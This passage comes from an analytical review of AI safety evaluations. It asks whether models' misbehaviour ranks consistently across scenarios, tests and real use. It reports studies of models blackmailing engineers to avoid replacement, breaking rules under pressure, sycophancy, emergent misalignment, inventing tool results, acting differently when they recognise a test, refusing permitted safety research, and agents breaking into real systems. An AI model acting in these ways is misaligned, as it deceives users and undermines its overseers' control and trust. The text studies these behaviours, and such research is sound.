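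Sehwag and colleagues emphasise that models' weaknesses depend on the subject. Violations were more common in scenarios about computer security, or about agents copying themselves and resisting control, than in those about biology or chemistry. But the models' ranking stayed mostly the same across subjects. For ten of the 12 models, the rank correlations between the four subjects range from 0.85 to 0.99. That is far more consistent than people's behaviour in most studies. However, all the scenarios use the same two kinds of tool and the same kinds of pressure, so a model's rank might change more in a task without a broken tool.

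The models misbehaved despite knowing the rule. When Sehwag and colleagues asked them directly, they said in over 99 per cent of scenarios that using the forbidden tool was not allowed. On ODCV-Bench, the 11 models that broke rules later judged between 61 and 96 per cent of their own violations to be unethical. Recognising misconduct and avoiding it are evidently different tasks, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the other.

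### Details that should not matter

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested details that, unlike pressure, give an agent no reason to break a rule. They took the idea from situationist experiments on people, one of which found that shoppers were more helpful near a pleasant smell. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A text might describe a picnic or a foul smell.

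The researchers placed each text before moral questions from three existing collections and compared the answers of four models. One collection contains 687 choices in which one option is clearly better, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. On these choices, unpleasant texts lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral option by an average of more than 30 percentage points, compared with no added text.

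Unpleasantness accounted for less than half of this fall. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by only a little over 10 points even in the most affected model. Llama 3.2 3B also did worse after pleasant texts, so any extra paragraph seems to have worsened its choices. Tone still had an effect, since unpleasant texts produced the fewest moral choices in all four models. Images had much smaller effects, of about 1 or 2 points at most. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect of the texts, but telling the models to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help.

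Shaw and colleagues conclude that their results support a situationist view of language models. The results show that a model's moral choices depend on more than the moral facts. But situationists also doubted that individuals keep their rank order across situations, and a change in average behaviour cannot test that. The distractor study reports each model separately, so it could in principle reveal a change of order, but it has too few models. With only four, the original order would reappear one time in 24 even if the texts scrambled it at random.

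The models differed in how strongly they reacted. Unpleasant texts made Qwen3-4B more than 20 percentage points more likely to call other people's everyday actions wrong, but had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4.1's judgements of the same actions. These reactions are comparable to the if-then profiles of the children at the summer camp, although researchers would need to repeat the test with new texts to see whether they last.

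### Threats to the model or its goals

The best-known scenarios of this kind come from Anthropic. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an early version from Anthropic's Claude 4 documentation in his post *Agentic Misalignment*. In this scenario, the model reads emails implying that an engineer will soon replace it with a new system and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair.

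Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers. VentureBeat reports that leading models used blackmail in 65 to 96 per cent of cases when they faced both a conflict of goals and a threat of replacement. Without threats to themselves or their goals, the models almost always behaved harmlessly. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* explains that the researchers deliberately left the models no way to achieve their goals except through harmful behaviour, and that models preferred ethical options when these were available.

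According to Fortune (2025), the researchers saw the consistency across developers as a sign of a fundamental risk rather than one company's mistake. Consistency here means that different models behaved alike, which is almost the opposite of rank-order consistency. If every model is harmless in one situation and most resort to blackmail in another, the situation has a very large effect, but there is little rank order to compare. The experiment can therefore detect a shift shared by the models much better than a change in their order.

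*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tests a prompting method for ethical reasoning, later repeated the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage. Every model clearly refused to take part in espionage. In the blackmail scenario, models either refused or hedged, though many of the hedged answers seem to be refusals cut off by a length limit. The newer models may behave better in general, or they may have learned how to respond to these widely discussed scenarios. The replication cannot distinguish these explanations, and *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public scenarios. More generally, test results may not predict how models behave in use if the models recognise that they are being tested.

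### Sycophancy in unlike tasks

The term "sycophancy" covers several different behaviours. A model may give up a correct answer because a user objects, flatter a user who has behaved badly, or accept a false premise, such as by "proving" a false theorem. Researchers have built separate benchmarks for these behaviours, including SycEval for facts, ELEPHANT for users' self-image and BrokenMath for false theorems. A model could well resist pressure in mathematics but side with every user in a dispute with an ex-partner.

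Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open models three of ELEPHANT's tasks. The models answer requests for personal advice, judge forum posts by people whom other users had found to be in the wrong, and agree or disagree with statements that contain an unsupported assumption. Each item appears in eight wordings, in which the user might, for example, sound confident, ask for reassurance, mention being upset or ask for an independent judgement.

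The researchers measured sensitivity to wording as the share of wording pairs for the same item that lead to different verdicts. If a model sides with the user in two of the eight wordings, for example, 12 of the 28 pairs differ, which gives a score of 0.43. The highest possible score is 0.57. Llama 3.2 3B agreed with 50 per cent of the statements in their neutral wording and had an average sensitivity of 0.23.

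Models generally sided with the user more often in the advice and forum tasks, but several changed their verdicts more in the task with unsupported assumptions. On a subset of the items, asking for reassurance raised agreement with these assumptions by 22 percentage points, and asking for an independent judgement lowered it by 20. On the forum posts, the same requests moved the verdicts by 15 and 4 points respectively. Paraphrases of the requests had similar effects.

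Some of the measured sycophancy could be response bias. Agreeing always counts as sycophantic in the task with assumptions, as does finding the user innocent in the forum task. Adding well-founded statements to the first task and posts by people who had done nothing wrong to the second would expose this bias, as reverse-keyed items do on a questionnaire.

The nine models' separate profiles can show whether a new wording changes their order within a task. Testing whether sycophancy is one trait requires comparing the models' ranks across advice, forum posts and assumptions, and nine models would give only a rough answer. Huang and colleagues advise against treating scores from the different tasks as measurements on one scale.

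Even when a model only has to defend a fact, small details of the scenario affect how it behaves. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined SycEval's claim that models give in more often when the user objects before they answer than after. They noticed that the early objections always name an answer, such as "I think the answer is C", while the weaker late objections only tell the model it is wrong.

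They therefore added a version in which the late objections also name an answer. They tested three small models, two of them on both multiple-choice and open questions, and took 20 answers to each item in each version. Models adopted the user's view more often when the objection named an answer, by 14 to 50 percentage points depending on the model and the wording. When both the early and late objections named an answer, timing had the opposite effect to the one SycEval claims in three of the five comparisons.

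They also moved an instruction about the format of the reply, which has nothing to do with the user's opinion. When it appeared with the original question instead of with the objection, Qwen2.5-3B gave in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often on the same 36 questions. The gap between the two models changed by almost 27 points, enough to reverse the order of any two models that started with a smaller gap. The wording of the instruction also changed slightly, so its position may not explain the whole effect. In a test with open questions, where the wording stayed identical, moving the instruction lowered the rate of giving in by 5.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and had no effect on Qwen3-4B.

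Gupta and colleagues cite similar effects outside sycophancy. One researcher found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions changed safety scores by 5 to 20 points, and others found that formatting changes could shift accuracy by as much as 76 points. A 10-point difference between two models on a single template is therefore weak evidence that they would differ in the same direction on another. Averaging over several templates would help for the same reason that averaging over unlike tasks does.

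### Narrow training and broad misconduct

The correlations among Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours do not show whether training a model on one behaviour changes its other behaviours. In 2025, Betley and colleagues tested this for a harmful behaviour by training models to write insecure code. The models then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

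In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on one kind of bad example. They asked each copy 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics, ten times each. In a separate test, each copy read descriptions of a well-behaved and a harmful AI system and chose the one it resembled more.

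| Training examples | Questions with a harmful answer in at least one of ten runs | Trials in which the copy chose the harmful system |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The copy trained on insecure code is the clearest case of narrow training changing unrelated behaviour, since bad medical advice is already quite close to dangerous advice in general. That copy also gave harmful answers to the fewest questions. The middle column counts a question if at least one of ten answers was harmful, so its percentages are higher than they would be for single answers. A copy with a one in ten chance of answering each question harmfully would reach 65 per cent. The training therefore made harmful answers more likely on many subjects without making the copies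 harmful every time.

How the copies described themselves was less predictable. The copy trained on bad security advice had the highest rate of harm but identified with the well-behaved system in every trial. The researchers also showed each copy one of its own answers next to an invented one and asked which it would be more likely to give. The copy trained on bad financial advice picked its own harmful answers 99 per cent of the time, while the copy trained on insecure code picked its own 14 per cent of the time. Early tests on Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split.

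One explanation of emergent misalignment is that bad examples teach the model to play a malicious character, who then behaves badly everywhere. This fits the copies that both gave harmful answers and described themselves as harmful. It fits the other three less well, because their character apparently acted differently but described itself almost as before. A developer who relied on self-descriptions would have judged these three copies safe.

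The copies differed only in their extra training, so this is better evidence than any correlation across finished models that different kinds of misconduct can share a cause. It does not show that good behaviour spreads in the same way. The published rates also combine all 350 questions, so they can't show whether the copies would rank in the same order on stereotypes as on dangerous advice.

Researchers can also look for a shared cause inside a model. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) searched an 8-billion-parameter model for patterns of internal activity that differ between, for example, extraverted and introverted reactions to the same situation. They then strengthened or weakened one pattern for each Big Five trait while the model advised users in a separate set of situations.

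The model normally recommended the extraverted option 45 per cent of the time. Strengthening the pattern for extraversion raised this to 66 per cent, and weakening it lowered the figure to 40. Strengthening the pattern for neuroticism raised the corresponding figure from 21 per cent to 44, and weakening it lowered the figure to 10. The figure for openness hardly changed, rising from 52 per cent to 54 when the pattern was strengthened and staying at 52 when it was weakened. At least 94 per cent of the answers remained coherent throughout, so incoherent answers do not explain the changes.

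The same interventions also affected a different set of social tasks. Strengthening extraversion improved the model's performance on tasks that required expressive skill but worsened it on tasks that required attention to detail. Zhang and colleagues think these effects match research on human personality, but with so many abilities and traits to compare, some matches would probably occur by chance.

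These results suggest that one internal cause can influence a model's choices in many situations, much as a trait is supposed to in people. But the 21-point rise is an average, so the model may have changed a little in every situation or a lot in a few. The study also changed a single model artificially, so it cannot show whether ordinary differences between models come from such patterns.

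## From test scenarios to behaviour in use

A company that gives customers access to a model wants to know how the model will behave in situations nobody has scripted. Some researchers study this by predicting a model's results on tasks they left out of the analysis. Others compare test results with records of actual use.

### Predicting tasks left out of the analysis

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that a model can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. Designers of ability tests, by contrast, usually assume that more is better. In item response theory, a standard method for scoring examinations, the chance of solving a problem rises steadily with a person's ability.

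Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option is the right answer because it is worth the most on average ($15). A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each item a lower and an upper limit on the propensity scale and call the range between them the ideal band. On a scale of risk aversion, the band for this item runs from −3 to +1. The chance of a correct answer is

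chance = A × L(a(θ − lower limit)) × L(a(upper limit − θ))

where θ is the model's propensity, L(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a sets how sharply the chance drops near the limits. The constant A makes the chance exactly 1 in the middle of the band. With their formula's basic slope set to 1, a model at −1 always answers this item correctly. The chance is 90 per cent at 0, 54 per cent at +1 and 17 per cent at +2. If an item has no upper limit, the formula turns into the usual one for ability.

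The researchers wrote about 250 easy items for each of four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They estimated each model's θ as the value that made its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. When they instructed twelve models to lean one way or the other, the estimates mostly followed the instructions, with correlations of at least 0.9 for most models and propensities. This shows that the scale responds to deliberate changes, but not that a model's score without instructions predicts its behaviour outside the test.

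The test on other tasks used six existing benchmarks, including law-school and university entrance examinations. A statistical program was trained on five of them to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, then made predictions for the sixth. One version used only how much each question demanded of 18 abilities, and the other also used the question's ideal bands on three propensities. The program was scored on how often it ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong.

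Adding the propensities raised this figure by 0.019 on average, or about two more correctly ranked pairs in every hundred. The figure rose for ten of 12 models, but those models come from only four families. When the program had already seen other questions from the same benchmark, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Overconfidence should matter most on a set of 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text. Even there, rating the questions for overconfidence raised the figure only from about 0.68 to 0.69.

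The abstract claims that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on held-out tasks, but the information added in these comparisons describes the questions, not the model's own estimated propensity. The gain shows that knowing whether a question penalises overconfidence helps prediction, but it doesn't show that a model with a high overconfidence score on the 250 invented items will also be overconfident in an entrance examination. The outcome being predicted was also a correct answer, which is rather different from conduct such as deceiving a user.

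In October, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 28 propensities, including risk aversion, the Big Five, narcissism and respect for tradition, and released 8,376 items in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. A language model wrote each item to separate two neighbouring levels of a propensity, and recorded the range of levels at which a model should answer correctly. A second language model then judged the range without seeing the range the first had recorded.

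The two ranges were identical for 30.5 per cent of the items and within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the first model used only six ranges, each equally often. A rater who answered "−2 to +2" every time, without reading the items, would be within one level for two-thirds of them. The share of identical ranges varied from 6 per cent for psychopathy to 62 per cent for cooperativeness. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to estimate any model's propensities or to predict behaviour, and they say its quality will depend on how well it does so.

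### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI built test items from real conversations instead of inventing them. They took conversations between users and an earlier ChatGPT model, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another language model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the rate of each kind as a forecast and compared it with the rate in real conversations after the release.

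They did this for three releases, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. For GPT-5.4, they improved the method after the release but finalised their forecasts before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The table gives seven of the 20 results as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Observed | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
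| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator and acting as if it had searched | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The first five forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate, but the last was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the real ChatGPT system, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that a perfect replay would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

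Across all three releases, forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between forecast and outcome, but the previous model's rates alone correlate with the outcome at 0.87. In the main test, which the researchers preregistered, their forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. The forecasts were more useful for the 11 behaviours whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer than the no-change assumption for eight of them.

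The simulation also did better than one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over the three releases, there were 13 changes of at least that size in disallowed content. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of them, and the usual test did so for seven. Three of the test's six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the scores could not show a change.

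The same grader judged the simulated and the real replies, so if it overlooks some form of misbehaviour, both rates will be too low and the forecast will still look accurate. The results also apply only to ordinary chat, because the researchers left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and OpenAI's coding agent.

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because its next step depends on files and outside services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate tool responses in coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When a judge model compared a real session with a simulated one, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time with a basic simulator, and 49.5 per cent of the time when the simulator had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. The sessions therefore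 looked realistic to this judge, which is weaker evidence than an accurate forecast of the agent's behaviour would be.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's records. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. For three recent models, the forecasts were off by a factor of less than three on average. Individual forecasts could be much worse, with 95 per cent falling within a factor of about 11 in either direction. Errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents' work.

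Sheahan and Carroll also ranked five OpenAI models on each kind of misbehaviour, both by their rate on WildChat and by their rate in use. The rank correlation averaged 0.57 across 18 kinds. This directly measures rank-order consistency between a test and actual use, although five models from one developer are a very small sample. The test consisted of real conversations, so scripted scenarios would probably predict use less accurately.

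In another comparison, 11 models from several developers ranked almost identically (rank correlation 0.97) on WildChat and on Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages high-stakes scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a broad tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high, or that Petri's average may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up. Newer models also tended to score better on both measures, which would raise the correlation even if the two had little else in common.

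### Models that recognise a test

Like job candidates who work out what the assessors want, a model may behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI has said that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. In 2025, the company reported that new training had cut its o3 model's rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent across a range of tests. It added that rare but serious failures remained, and that models' growing ability to recognise tests might have distorted the results.

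Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different kinds of test are by asking GPT-5.2, in a fresh conversation, to classify transcripts. It classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from each group of traditional tests. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility while working. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its own reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in 0.018 per cent of real conversations and 26.8 per cent of tests for scheming.

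In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined which features of a test let models recognise it as a test. They tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. Their simulated environment copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A model might recognise such a test from the environment, for instance because a tool returns implausible results, or from the task itself.

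To separate these clues, the researchers took tasks from Institute staff's real use of Claude Code and ran them through the simulated environment. They showed models a real and a simulated transcript and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, and most did worse than chance. But the models identified the simulated transcript much more often when it came from a sabotage scenario, which suggests that they were recognising the task rather than the environment. They often remarked that the situation was unusually sensitive.

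Souly and colleagues argue that a task that looks like a test to the model can still predict its behaviour in use. The same task would look like a test in real use too, and the model would behave the same way. This is reasonable as long as the real task looks as much like a test as the staged one. Nobody can check that until models do such work routinely, and by then it may no longer look like a test to them.

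The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. A language model flagged a few cases, but human reviewers checked a sample and judged them all to be false alarms. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help, especially with research meant to make models less inclined to preserve themselves or report wrongdoing. Two similar refusals occurred in the Institute's own work. In one, Sonnet 4.5 declined to reformat descriptions of the test scenarios because the research involved deception. These anecdotes show that behaviour seen in the tests can recur in use, but not how often. The absence of sabotage is harder to generalise, because a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

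### One model in different products

A model's behaviour in use also depends on the product around it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two medical systems that use the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone gives both systems the same score, so it can't show which is safer. The paper treats behaviour as a function of the model, the surrounding software and instructions, and the context of use, so testing only the model leaves the other two unknown.

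A review of 16 benchmarks supports the argument, as none of them scores whether an answer helps the user to check it. The researchers also tested three models with four sets of instructions, in 180 transcripts. On a scale from 0 to 2 for helping users check an answer, instructions written for this purpose raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 under every set of instructions. This resembles a person-by-task interaction, with models in place of people and products in place of tasks. A company that compared the two models under plain instructions would see almost no difference.

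Vishwarupe and colleagues answer four objections. The first is that only tests of the model alone allow fair comparisons between developers. They reply that one could compare models inside a few standard set-ups. The second is that companies already monitor their products. They reply that clicks and customer retention measure the company's goals, not the user's. The third is that their review is too small, but they added five benchmarks to their original 11 and saw the same pattern. The fourth is that their scoring scheme comes largely from research on how people work with computers, so they may have found what researchers in that field look for. They accept that another scheme would give different results, but maintain that evidence about a model can't by itself support claims about a product.

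Their argument shows that a model's test score does not determine its behaviour in a product, but the score can still predict that behaviour. Assessors at an assessment centre don't know which boss a candidate will get, yet their ratings correlate at about 0.29 with later performance. Researchers would have to measure how much less accurate the predictions become when the product changes, and 180 transcripts about one helpful feature provide little evidence about misconduct. Replaying real conversations partly answers the objection, because the model responds to real users' messages in something close to the finished product.

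### Agents that attacked real systems

In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. These disclosures are case reports, like a doctor's account of one patient's unexpected reaction to a drug. They prove that such conduct is possible, however many other tests end without an attack. Estimating how often it happens would require knowing how many comparable runs ended that way.

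The incidents also show a gap in what the tests measured. A security test scores how well an agent can break into a system. It does not measure the agent's propensity to stay within the systems it has permission to attack, and that propensity can't be inferred from a high score. The damage also occurred before release, because the agents reached real systems while developers were still testing the agents.

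In one of the attacks, hundreds of agents took part after exchanging messages with one another. Their failures were not independent, so it would be wrong to count them as hundreds of separate ones. Testing one agent at a time would also poorly predict how agents behave in a group.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model is tested on 904 scenarios, the number in Petrova and Burden's benchmark, and passes them all. If its true failure rate is p and the scenarios are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^904, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.0033. At 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.33 per cent, or about 3,300 failures per million uses. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million trials without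 a failure.

In use, each of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour was too rare in GPT-5.4's replies for the clean record to rule out. The most common occurred in 0.32 per cent of replies. Extremist content occurred in 4.6 of every 100,000, so a sample of 904 ordinary replies would have a 4 per cent chance of containing any.

The limit is higher if the scenarios are not independent. If many of them are variations on the same idea, so that the 904 amount to only 100 separate trials, passing them all is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. The limit is also higher for any particular behaviour. Petrova and Burden's scenarios cover 37 behaviours, with about 24 scenarios for each, and 24 passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to nearly 12 per cent.

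All these figures also assume that use resembles the scenarios. Researchers often make scenarios harder than ordinary use so that failures appear sooner. To forecast failures in use, they must also know how common the hard situations are. If a model fails in 20 per cent of hard situations and one conversation in 100,000 involves one, it will fail about twice per million conversations. If one in 1,000 does, it will fail about 200 times per million.

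Williams and colleagues suggest replaying a larger share of risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. This would make rare failures easier to find, but only those that past conversations can trigger. If a new model has abilities its predecessors lacked, it may fail in ways that no old conversation would trigger.

An average score does not limit the worst case. Adding scenarios makes the average more precise, but even a perfect average predicts behaviour in one new situation no better than the ceiling of √r allows. Suppose two models each fail once in 1,000 conversations. One fails at random, while the other always fails on a particular kind of request, which makes up one conversation in 1,000. Their averages are the same, but anyone who makes that request to the second model will see it fail. If the request becomes one in 20 among the users of a new product, the second model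 will fail 50 times in 1,000 conversations and the first still only once. Every copy of the second model has the same weakness, so anyone who discovers it can exploit it repeatedly.
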